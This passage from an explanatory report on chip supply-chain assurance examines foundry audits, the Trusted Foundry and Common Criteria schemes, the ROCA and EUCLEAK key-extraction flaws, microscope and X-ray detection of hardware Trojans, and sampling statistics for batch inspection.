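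Much of the other evidence also comes from machines the foundry controls. Fab equipment often stays in service for decades, according to Manufacturing Dive, and *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (Lapedus, 2020) reported that weaknesses in old equipment made chip makers a potential target for attackers. TSMC's contracts now require equipment to meet a newer security standard, SEMI E187. This should help keep intruders out, but it protects an auditor much less against the foundry itself, which could make a machine report the approved recipe while running another.

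Records from separate companies are harder to falsify consistently than records from one. A fab hiding an extra mask would also have to keep the auditor from finding it in the mask shop's production records and invoice. This check is weaker where one company makes both the masks and the wafers, as at Samsung's Hwaseong site in South Korea, which BSI (2025) certified for both activities together.

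### Announced, unannounced or permanent?

Existing audits rely heavily on visits prepared in advance. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), a guide for evaluators of security products, recommends that evaluators turn its requirements into a checklist before the visit. TSMC has yearly assessment visits for its information-security certificate and a full recertification every three years. Advance notice helps with technical work because the right engineers can be there and the foundry can set up a repeat run of the mask data preparation. It also gives the site time to fill in missing signatures and make sure everyone follows the rules the week of the visit.

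An auditor who visits unannounced gets a better picture of ordinary practice, such as shared passwords or handovers that only one person checks. Staff still get some warning, because visitors to a fab need protective clothing and an escort before they get near anything relevant to the audit.

Surprise also does little to improve the odds of seeing tampering as it happens. The water auditors spent four days on site in Hsinchu. An hour's work on a layout file, at a random time in the year, would have roughly one chance in 90 of falling within a visit of that length, and an insider could wait until the auditors had left. Surprise is more useful for copying the hashes of the foundry's logs before anyone can prepare them. At the next visit, the auditor can use those hashes to check whether anyone has rewritten the earlier entries.

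Keeping auditors in a fab at all times closes the gaps between visits, but it takes many people. Fabs run day and night, so each post has to be staffed for 168 hours a week, which takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Posts at data preparation, the mask shop, the production line and shipping would take 17 people before allowing for holidays or illness. These auditors still could not follow everything by eye, because TSMC's annual capacity of more than 16 million wafers comes to about 44,000 a day across all its sites. They also could not tell, just by watching an operator at a screen, whether the file on it is the right one.

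Resident auditors are better suited to simple physical tasks, such as witnessing a hash calculation, sealing a box of masks, or checking the seal when someone opens it. Some proposed agreements between rival states would put treaty inspectors in fabs to do this. A single customer could do it more cheaply by having an auditor present from when the layout arrives until the masks are sealed, and again whenever the masks leave storage. The auditor would then be present when the employee in the example swapped the file, but would still need the foundry's correction rules to recognise the swap.

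## What have accreditation and certification of chip factories delivered?

Two long-running schemes send assessors into chip factories. The Pentagon accredits companies that make custom chips for the American armed forces. Common Criteria, an international scheme, certifies security chips such as those in bank cards and passports. In both, the factory assessment covers how people handle designs, masks and wafers.

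### The Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004. The Pentagon then signed a ten-year contract with IBM as its only provider of secure foundry services, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). IBM later left the business, paying GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip division, according to Coleman's *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023). GlobalFoundries now holds the third such ten-year contract, according to Defense and Munitions' *US government awards Global Foundries new 3 billion dollar 10 year contract*.

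The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits companies across the whole chain, from design and mask making to fabrication, packaging and testing. A company accredited for any of these services is a Trusted Supplier. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained "by assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that produce and distribute critical components. This is a process audit, and the definition does not require the assessor to look at a chip.

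*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a presentation by the programme's outreach contractor (Chesebrough, 2024), gives the main criteria, which include security-cleared sites and staff, systems for managing quality and tracking changes, a chain-of-custody plan with supporting paperwork, internal and external audits, and process controls. Successful companies receive a certificate. The one DMEA (2018) issued to BAE Systems expresses the Pentagon's confidence in the company's ability to deliver trusted goods and services, lists five services from design to testing, and sets a renewal date two years later. It certifies the company rather than any particular chip or batch.

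DMEA had accredited 80 suppliers by 12 September 2022, according to *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2022). This is the latest readily available public count, and it covers every type of service, so only some of the 80 make wafers.

The most advanced accredited process appears to be GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre one, at its fab in Malta, New York. DMEA accredited it in March 2023, and in August 2023 Coleman reported no plan to go further. Intel (2026) has since announced the completion of a Pentagon programme that gave defence contractors access to 18A, its far more advanced process. Intel describes this as trusted manufacturing but doesn't claim DMEA accreditation for it.

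DMEA says that trusted suppliers will prevent tampering, intentional or accidental. However, a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities, chaired by Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, found that the programme mainly keeps classified information from people who shouldn't see it. The panel said the programme "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice keeps the chip itself intact. It also wrote that it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not subverted production.

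The panel's account fits the criteria better. A cleared employee with legitimate access to the mask data could still swap a layout file, as in the previous section's example. Vetting helps by making such a person harder to recruit. The programme also guarantees supply to government customers who order too few chips to interest most foundries, which may be its least disputed achievement.

### Why a Pentagon official said the model had failed

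In May 2020 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) gives the reasons.

Officials said that a modern fab could not meet the Pentagon's requirements and still compete commercially, because it needs engineers so specialised that it has to recruit them worldwide. No state-of-the-art fab had accreditation at the time, and market pressures were leaving accredited fabs with increasingly obsolete technology. Officials also thought the policy had fallen behind chip design, because customers can now load many sensitive functions into a chip after manufacture, without revealing them to the foundry.

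The model had failed to give the Pentagon access to modern technology, but none of this criticism concerns tampered chips. The failure is little evidence either way about whether the older chips delivered under it were sound.

According to Coleman, a new military GPS receiver, for example, needed a chip that no accredited supplier could make, and the Pentagon refused requests for an exemption. The receiver's team then devised its own safeguards for using a commercial foundry. It left military features out of the design the foundry would see, so that the customer could add them later, and the State Department agreed that such a chip was not subject to arms-export controls as manufactured. Getting access to the foundry took more than two years.

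### Checking data instead of people

The GPS project led to quantifiable assurance, a method the Pentagon began developing in 2020 for buying custom chips from ordinary commercial fabs. It starts from the "zero trust" principle that nothing the Pentagon buys is safe until someone has validated it. According to the DoD Inspector General, the team buying a chip analyses the threats, plans countermeasures and justifies any remaining risks. Someone else then checks that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct.

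Much of the evidence comes from data that factories already collect for quality control. According to Coleman's panel, an unexpected delay in a lot's progress might have given someone time to tamper with it, unusual process data could mean that the factory treated one customer's wafers differently, and production records can reveal whether the foundry made extra chips. Such data would not reveal a swapped layout file.

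The Pentagon tried the method on three chips, two of them designed by BAE Systems and one by Raytheon. Two used an Intel process and the third used GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre one. The results were mixed:

- The design teams and factories already recorded all the requested data except country of origin, and both foundries handed theirs over.
- The format varied, people compiled the data by hand, and reviewers found the volume daunting.
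- Licences for bought-in design blocks limited access to named individuals. Some vendors of design software wanted confidentiality agreements before anyone could even see their tools' output.
- Reviewers found inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data.

The panel reported before the analysis of the manufacturing data was complete, and the trial didn't cover packaging. The trial therefore showed only that commercial foundries can supply this kind of evidence, not how often the evidence would expose a Trojan.

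The panel compared the two approaches at length, and its main points were these:

| | Trusted Foundry | Quantifiable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on | Vetted people and controlled procedures | Data from design and production |
| Mainly protects | The secrecy of the design | The integrity of the chip |
| Suits | Older factories with little automation | Modern, highly automated factories |
| Main weakness | Does not verify the chip's integrity, and a vetted insider can still abuse access | Depends on foundries sharing data, and cannot by itself keep secrets from uncleared or foreign staff |
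| State in 2023 | Mature | Prototype |

The panel thought that the Pentagon needed both methods and that choosing between them was a mistake. It also disliked the newer method's name, saying that people can evaluate assurance with evidence and analysis but can't quantify it.

The panel found that mask making and wafer fabrication are the least vulnerable stages in the life of an advanced chip, which is its most awkward finding for anyone proposing factory audits. It put the highest risks in design, packaging, testing after fabrication, and configuration. It said the Pentagon had historically concentrated on the fab and should now spend its money elsewhere.

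It is hard for outsiders to judge how much weight this ranking deserves. The panel included people from the NSA, Intel and Qualcomm, and it heard classified briefings. But it published only ratings of "high", "medium" and "low", without incident counts to support them, and it simply asserts that undetected tampering at the fab would be extremely difficult. Perez and Pagliarini's quick attack on a finished layout doesn't settle the matter, because they altered their own design and didn't need to gain access to someone else's. The ranking is plausible for most attackers, and it agrees with the experts quoted earlier who expected tampering at the design stage. It is less reassuring about an attacker who already has someone inside the mask data office.

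### Can one security model be proved as good as another?

By 2022 the Pentagon was less eager to replace accreditation. A deputy under secretary told the DoD Inspector General that nobody could plan a transition until the new method had been proven to provide the required protection. Officials also said they had never intended the new method to replace accreditation. The Inspector General replied that their own earlier documents described the accreditation approach as "being phased out", but took no position in the report on which model worked better.

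A congressional committee objected to the demand for proof. In a passage that Coleman reproduces, the committee quotes the Pentagon's standard as protection "equal to or greater than" that of the Trusted Foundry, and warns that this created an "insurmountable hurdle" because the two approaches differ so much and any security model is hard to prove. This complaint led to Coleman's review.

The committee had a good point, because nobody had proved how much protection the Trusted Foundry provided, and so the newer method had no known level to match. The two approaches also protect different things, since an insider can alter a chip whose design is still secret, and a foreign engineer can copy a design without altering the chip.

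The Pentagon could partially compare the two systems by planting the same harmless alterations in chips made under each and counting how many were detected. This would give a detection rate only for those alterations, and an adversary would presumably try something else. It also wouldn't measure how well each system protects secrets.

### American policy in 2026

DoD's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) still requires custom chips for critical systems to come from accredited suppliers, and DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency concerned can approve another source.

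DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) gives buyers more options. Depending on what is available and suitable, they can use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or other risk-based methods that their leadership has approved. The new term means justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence, and it doesn't imply that anything is quantified. Using an accredited supplier counts as one piece of evidence.

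More detailed guidance followed on 25 August 2026, when the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and the first of three planned sets of recommended practices. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue has 18 categories, including design software and bought-in design blocks. The first set of practices is for chips whose failure could reduce a government capability but, according to the chip company Rambus, would not stop essential operations. The guidance tells programmes to use accredited processes unless they request a waiver, and to add checks whenever any work is done outside the accredited chain.

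Six years after an official declared the model a failure, it remains the default for custom chips, with other evidence filling the gaps. This is close to what Coleman's panel recommended. But most chips in American military systems are ordinary commercial products, which the rule doesn't cover. The panel noted that the Pentagon's work on quantifiable assurance also left them out.

### Common Criteria and its site visits

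Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) covers the product and the sites where people develop and make it. A sponsor, usually the manufacturer, writes down what the product protects and against which threats. It then hires a licensed laboratory, which studies the design documents, tests the product, tries to break into it and examines the sites. A government body such as BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Certificates carry an assurance level from 1 to 7. Security chips typically reach level 5 or 6, with a plus sign if they meet extra requirements.

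Evaluators visit the factory mainly to check a requirement called ALC_DVS, for "development security". The manufacturer must describe the physical, procedural and personnel measures that protect the design's confidentiality and integrity, and the evaluator must confirm that staff apply them. Smart-card chips are usually evaluated against a stricter version, ALC_DVS.2, which also requires the manufacturer to explain why the measures are sufficient. A site can obtain its own certificate, which evaluators of later products can reuse for a limited time. The descriptions of Toppan's mask shop and NXP's Austin fab in the previous section come from this kind of site certification.

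The factory undergoes a process audit much like DMEA's, but the laboratory also attacks samples of the chip, for instance with lasers, fine probes and measurements of power consumption. These attacks might reveal a Trojan, but they are meant to find weaknesses in the product as designed. The scheme doesn't require the laboratory to delayer a production chip and compare it with the layout.

The sponsor chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a commercial reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. The government body provides some protection because it reviews the laboratory's work and can refuse a certificate.

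### Two flaws in certified products

In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library from the German chip maker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. They named the flaw ROCA, after the title of their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017). An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes has the private key. To save time, Infineon's library chose only primes of the form

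p = c · M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes, and c and a vary from key to key. For a 2,048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes and takes up about 971 of the 1,024 bits in p. Dividing p by M must leave a remainder that is a power of 65537, which rules out nearly all the primes that a sound generator could pick. The researchers guessed a remainder for a smaller divisor of M, so that there were fewer possibilities to try, and used a known mathematical method to calculate the rest of the prime.

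They needed only the public key. In the worst case, one processor core would take less than three months to break a 1,024-bit key and less than 100 years to break a 2,048-bit key. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand cores would break the 2,048-bit key in about five weeks. The library had been in use since at least 2012, in products certified at level 5+, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

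About 750,000 Estonian identity cards were among them. Requiring each card to generate its own keys did not protect them, because the chip's key generator was flawed.

The other flaw, EUCLEAK, affected a different calculation. Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, described it in a paper of the same name. Many devices sign messages with a method called ECDSA, in which one part of the signature is

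s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Here h comes from the message, d is the private key, and k is a secret random number that the device uses only once. The values r and n are public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and obtain the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

The time Infineon's library took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with k, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the differences. Roche used these differences to extract the key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts. An attacker would need roughly $11,000 worth of equipment and would have to open the device and record its emissions for a few minutes. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

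ROCA and EUCLEAK were both flaws in a software library, not in manufacturing. They are evidence about Common Criteria evaluation in general, but not about whether assessors visiting a factory would notice tampering.

The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK show how little repeated evaluations may add. If each had an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Either the chance was much lower than 10%, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second is likely at least part of the explanation, because evaluators can reuse earlier results when a library appears in a new product, and laboratories look for similar things. A buyer shouldn't count 80 certificates as 80 separate checks. The same applies when many products rely on one site certificate.

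### What certification does achieve

After ROCA, Infineon pointed out that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. This defence is fair in principle, because a certificate is a judgement about the attacks that evaluators know of when they test the product. But it is not a strong one in these two cases, because evaluators had the means to find both flaws. The mathematical method behind the ROCA attack and the discovery that uneven timing can reveal keys both date from the 1990s.

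A better defence is that certified chips are hard to attack even when they have flaws. EUCLEAK required physical possession of the device, specialised skills and laboratory equipment, and NinjaLab still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because logging in without such a device is riskier. ROCA fits this defence less well, because an attacker needed only a public key and enough computing time.

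Some statistical support also comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2024), which used software to match many Common Criteria certificates with publicly reported vulnerabilities. It found that some of the scheme's security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This may be because the requirements work, because careful manufacturers are more likely to take them on, or because outside researchers find the products harder to study.

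Defenders of the American programme can make a similar case for vetted staff, controlled access and documented custody. These measures plausibly reduce design theft and the number of people in a position to tamper. Nobody knows how much they reduce tampering itself. Insiders who decide against tampering leave no record of it, and no foundry Trojan has been publicly confirmed at any site, accredited or not, so tampering rates at accredited and unaccredited sites can't be compared.

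## Can inspection of a finished chip show that it matches the design?

A laboratory can take a production chip apart and compare it with its layout, at least if the chip comes from an older process. Neither accreditation scheme requires this. In what is probably the most thorough public trial, researchers found 37 of 40 small changes among 3.4 million cells. A team with some of the same members later used the same images to show that an attacker who chose the changes carefully could have avoided detection.

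### From package to picture

A chip's transistors form a thin layer on a slab of silicon hundreds of micrometres thick, with the wiring stacked above them. After opening the package, a laboratory can reach the transistors from either side. Removing and imaging the layers one at a time from the front gives the fullest record because it shows what connects to what, but the layers on advanced chips are so thin that it is hard to remove one evenly without damaging the next. The laboratory can instead remove the slab from the back. One set of pictures then shows the underside of every standard cell, but not the wiring above.

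Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, worked from the back:

1. A computer-controlled mill removes most of the silicon.
2. An etching chemical, choline hydroxide, dissolves the rest and exposes the cells.
3. A scanning electron microscope photographs the surface in overlapping tiles.
4. Software stitches the tiles together, flips the result (the layout shows the chip from the front) and corrects distortions. Stitching errors had made the image slightly trapezoid.
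5. Software lays the layout over the image, cuts out the picture of each cell and checks it.

Where the layout shows filler, the software looks for vias, the small vertical connections between transistors and wires. Vias appear as bright dots in the image. A working gate has them and filler doesn't, so dots in a filler cell suggest an added circuit. Where the layout shows a gate, the software compares the cell's image with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip.

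To compare cells within one chip, a laboratory needs to know only where each cell is, how large it is and which cells share a type, so the foundry doesn't have to reveal what is inside its standard cells. Puschner and colleagues published their layouts with only this information, using anonymous labels. But if someone had altered every cell of one type in the same way, the cells would still match each other, and this comparison wouldn't reveal the change.

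### Forty changes in four chips

The team had genuine chips in four process sizes because one member, Thorben Moos, had designed them during his doctorate. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos altered the layouts because nobody could alter the finished chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. For the software, changing the layout creates the same mismatch as changing the chip.

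Each layout received ten changes at random positions. Four replaced a working gate with filler, so that the chip appeared to contain an added circuit. The other six replaced a gate with a different one of the same size.

| Process size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
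| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found every added cell, which supports the earlier view that comparison with the layout reliably catches new circuitry. It missed three changes, all of them replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

There were 517 false alarms in total, or about one for every 6,600 cells. At 28 nanometres only about one alert in 52 was genuine, but a person can look through a few hundred pictures fairly quickly. Dirt is a harder problem, because a person can't check a hidden cell by looking at the same picture again. Dirt affected 161 cells across the four chips, and according to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row on the smallest chip.

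Ten changes per chip is also a small test. Finding all 18 replaced cells at the three larger sizes is still statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. From three out of six at 28 nanometres, one can conclude little more than that the miss rate is neither very low nor very high. The changes were not working Trojans, and the images would not have revealed a change made only in the wiring.

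Each chip had only 1 to 2 square millimetres of circuitry to examine. At the 28-nanometre chip's rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, a large processor of 800 square millimetres would take one microscope more than three years. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022), in *EVHA*, aimed to scan a 16-square-millimetre chip from a 22-nanometre process in less than a day, partly by taking coarse pictures first and detailed ones only where needed. If they achieved this, the large processor would take about 50 days at the same rate.

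Steffen Becker of the Bochum team told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He thought the procedure was worthwhile only if someone already had a concrete suspicion. This seems right for ordinary commercial chips, but a government buying a few thousand chips for a weapon might reasonably pay for an inspection even without a concrete suspicion.

### Gates that look the same from the back

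After the 2023 trial, it was unclear whether poor images or the cells themselves had caused the three misses. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a team led by Kolja Dorschel, which included three members of the original group, reanalysed the images to find out.

Dorschel's team reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, the software aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so dirt or noise in one picture hardly mattered. It then scored the similarity of each pair of types by the share of their vias that coincided. If two types have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1. To find a Trojan, the software checked whether another type fit a cell significantly better than the type named in the layout.

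The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original method missed. The table covers only replaced cells, so the original method's false-alarm figures are slightly lower than in the previous table.

| Process size | Original method: found | Original method: false alarms | New method: found | New method: false alarms | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
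| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The researchers report fewer false alarms at three of the four sizes, but their own figures show a reduction at only two. At 65 nanometres, the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias so often that the original method is clearly better. They recommend combining the two methods, since each works on images where the other makes errors.

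The last column is more worrying. It counts pairs of cells that have the same width and via pattern but different functions. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect match, but its closest pairs scored 0.97. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions" because nearly all of them consist of a gate and its logical opposite. For example, a buffer passes on its input unchanged, while an inverter swaps 1s and 0s. Four of the five pairs at 28 nanometres were of this kind.

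The fifth, like the pair at 90 nanometres, consisted of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if they are the same. The pair at 40 nanometres consisted of a cell that supplies a constant 1 and another that supplies a constant 0.

Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, because their via patterns are identical. An attacker would also have many places to use them. The researchers counted about 9,600 cells with an identical-looking opposite on the 28-nanometre chip and about 8,300 on the 90-nanometre chip, but only 31 on the 40-nanometre chip. The 9,600 are still less than 1% of the cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so random changes would rarely involve them.

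Detection rates from random changes can be misleading. Dorschel's team simulated an attacker swapping cells within the ten most similar pairs of each library. At 90 nanometres, the original picture comparison had found all six planted replacements, but it missed almost all of these swaps. The new method caught nearly all the swaps outside the one identical pair. At 28 nanometres, it often failed on all five identical pairs but did much better on the other five.

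A few such swaps can do serious harm. The researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, and found that three swaps in a 65-nanometre version or two in a 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, without any change to the wiring. They did not manufacture the altered chips. They acknowledge that the change would become obvious once a program tried a forbidden action, so testing such actions should expose it. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would be harder to find this way but would need many more swaps.

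These results come from one set of images and four cell libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at smaller sizes, and the average similarity score was indeed higher at 28 nanometres (0.5) than at the three larger sizes (0.35 to 0.37). But only one library was at 28 nanometres, so it is hard to tell whether the higher score is due to the smaller size or to how that library's designers drew the cells. Another study that they cite found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library.

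The study also considers only images taken from the back of the chip and only swaps between cells of the same library. Detecting changes to the doping or wiring would require a different kind of inspection. Imaging from the front might distinguish some similar cells, but the researchers expect it to help little with true inversions, whose contacts are in the same places. Microscopy that reveals doping, as in the experiment by Sugawara and colleagues, could distinguish some of them, but it would cost much more.

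### Keeping look-alikes out of the design

The designer can avoid most of this trouble by telling the layout software not to use those cells. For the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues banned all nine types of cell that appeared in the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power consumption rose by 0.022%.

The foundry's library still contains the banned cells, so an attacker can still insert one. But an inspector should notice the swap, because the design no longer has any cell that looks just like it. Each library needs only one analysis, using either the foundry's own files or photographs of a chip. Dorschel's team would also like foundries to require a minimum visual difference between cells when they draw new libraries.

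This is a very cheap precaution for a designer who plans to have chips inspected. It doesn't help a buyer of finished commercial chips, who had no say in which cells the designer used. Without inspection the ban achieves nothing, because it makes swaps visible but does not prevent them. The researchers give priority to controls on the layout file, including protected submission and traceable change logs.

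### X-ray images of intact chips

X-rays pass through a chip without destroying it, so a buyer could in principle use the same chip that an examiner has checked. But no existing X-ray lens focuses finely enough to show a modern transistor.

Ptychography needs no such lens. *New X-ray world record*, from the Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute, describes how researchers there move a sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps with the next. At every step, a detector records how the sample scatters the X-rays. A computer reconstructs an image from these patterns, and combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. For the record results, the researchers used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and few places have one.

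The best published resolution on a chip is 4 nanometres, which the Swiss team achieved in 2024 with a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process. The team's previous record, from 2017, was 15 nanometres. The team found that a slight wobble in the beam had been blurring its images, so it took many short exposures at each point and grouped those taken with the beam in the same position.

The inspection that set this record damaged the chip, because the researchers used an ion beam to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data took 40 hours (Physics Today, 2024). If the piece covered about 20 square micrometres of the chip's surface, a full square millimetre would take more than 200 years at that rate. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one, but a square millimetre would still take more than five years. The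 upgrade has since taken place, but Holler (2026), a physicist on the team, still gave 4 nanometres as the chip result when he described the new equipment.

Larger samples are possible at lower resolution. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a scan, at an American synchrotron, of a 25 by 93 by 4 micrometre piece of a 16-nanometre chip. The scan took 12.5 hours, and one step of the reconstruction took another 362 hours on eight graphics processors. Scanning a square millimetre at that rate would take more than seven months. The researchers also used a neural network, trained on images of similar chips, to add detail. An auditor should be wary of the added detail, because a network that has learned what chips normally look like might smooth over the irregularity that reveals a Trojan.

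A related technique, laminography, tilts the chip in the beam so that nobody has to cut out a piece. The Swiss team used it to image another 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. However, the tilt prevents the detector from recording the chip from every angle. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), which also used a 16-nanometre chip, reported that some features remained ambiguous in depth even after a dense scan.

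*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022), an article about this work, promised that laminography would reveal any trade secret or hardware Trojan. That goes well beyond the published results. A complete scan of a processor at sufficient resolution would take far too long, and a doping change adds so few atoms that it probably wouldn't show up. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, although Levi and Aeppli are among its co-authors. It describes such methods as too slow for large-scale chip inspection and proposes saving time by exploiting the regular structure of chips. This would also reduce the X-ray dose, and with it the risk of damaging a chip that the buyer hopes to use.

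Smaller X-ray machines don't need a synchrotron, but they show less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory instrument that can resolve features of 160 nanometres, compared with 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre for typical commercial ones. Infrared light, which a chip's owner can use at home, shows even less detail.

Public results from current processes are therefore fragmentary. Researchers have imaged a tiny piece of a 7-nanometre chip with X-rays, and failure analysts have stripped layers from 10-nanometre chips for electron microscopy. The most advanced processes are now around 2 nanometres. Published trials in which someone planted changes and others searched a whole circuit for them appear to stop at 28 nanometres, so nobody outside the industry or government can say how often such changes would be detected on a leading AI processor.

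### What if the reference is wrong?

Puschner and colleagues, Dorschel's team, and Al Hasan and colleagues all assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors. This is reasonable for a study of foundries, but a buyer reading the results can easily forget it. If a backdoor was already in the design, as was apparently the case with the contactless-card chip that Quarkslab examined, the reference contains it too, so comparing the chip with the reference won't reveal it, even with better microscopes.

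The customer should send the reference file directly to the laboratory, along with its hash. If the laboratory asks the foundry for the file instead, and a foundry employee has replaced the customer's layout, as in the earlier example, the laboratory may receive the altered file, and the altered chip will match it.

The simplest option for an inspector who has no trusted reference is to compare several chips of the same type. This can reveal a Trojan that is in only some of them, but if every chip has it, they will all match.

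A designer can also build part of the reference into the chip. Al Hasan and colleagues propose using empty space in the layout for a small circuit that contains every type of standard cell in the design. Because the circuit is separate and simple, a tester can try all its inputs in seconds and confirm that each cell works correctly. The laboratory then photographs these cells and compares the rest of the chip with them. It therefore doesn't need a known-good chip, and a foundry would find it harder to alter every cell of one type unnoticed. The laboratory still needs a trustworthy layout to know which cell belongs where.

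The most ambitious option is to work out the whole circuit from the pictures. *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images* (Zhu, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover a chip's cell library from electron-microscope images without a trusted reference. The inspector must also trace the wiring. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues adapted commercial design software to compare the connections in a layout recovered by microscope with those in another layout. They had to extend the software because it is designed for layouts that include transistors, which pictures of the metal layers don't show.

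An inspector who has both the cells and the wiring can reconstruct the netlist and look for undocumented functions. This is the only one of the three options that could expose a backdoor in the original design. Al Hasan and colleagues warn that such reverse engineering is very expensive and can take months. The inspector must also judge what an unexplained circuit is for, and the dispute over the ProASIC3 shows how hard that can be.

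## How much does inspecting a sample say about the other chips?

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can use it only on a sample and must infer from the results whether the other chips were altered. The strength of that inference depends largely on how many chips an attacker altered, which the buyer doesn't know.

### The odds of catching an altered chip

Suppose a batch contains N chips, someone has altered K of them, and a laboratory inspects n chips drawn at random. The first chip is genuine with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, N − K − 1 of the remaining N − 1 chips are genuine, so the next one is genuine with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these n fractions gives the chance that the laboratory sees only genuine chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is therefore

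If K chips in a batch of N have been altered, and an auditor picks n chips at random without replacement, the probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − [(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)].

Statisticians call the underlying distribution hypergeometric. If the sample is a small part of the batch, the fractions are nearly equal and the result is close to

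1 − (1 − K/N)^n.

The table shows the chance of detection when a laboratory destroys 300 chips from a batch of 10,000. The last two columns allow for an imperfect inspection in two ways.

| Altered chips | Inspection recognises every altered chip | Inspection misses half of them at random | Even chance that inspection can't recognise this kind of change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
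| 10 | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The laboratory can make up for random misses, such as when dirt covers the altered spot, by paying to inspect more chips. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are altered, inspecting 600 instead of 300 raises the chance of catching at least one from 78% back to 95%. A larger sample doesn't help if the attacker has swapped two gates that look identical under the microscope, because the inspector will miss the swap in every chip, even if the laboratory destroys all 10,000 to inspect them.

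If all 300 chips pass, the result shows only that a batch with 100 or more altered chips would probably have failed. It doesn't mean the batch is 95% likely to be clean. A batch with ten altered chips would pass about three times in four.

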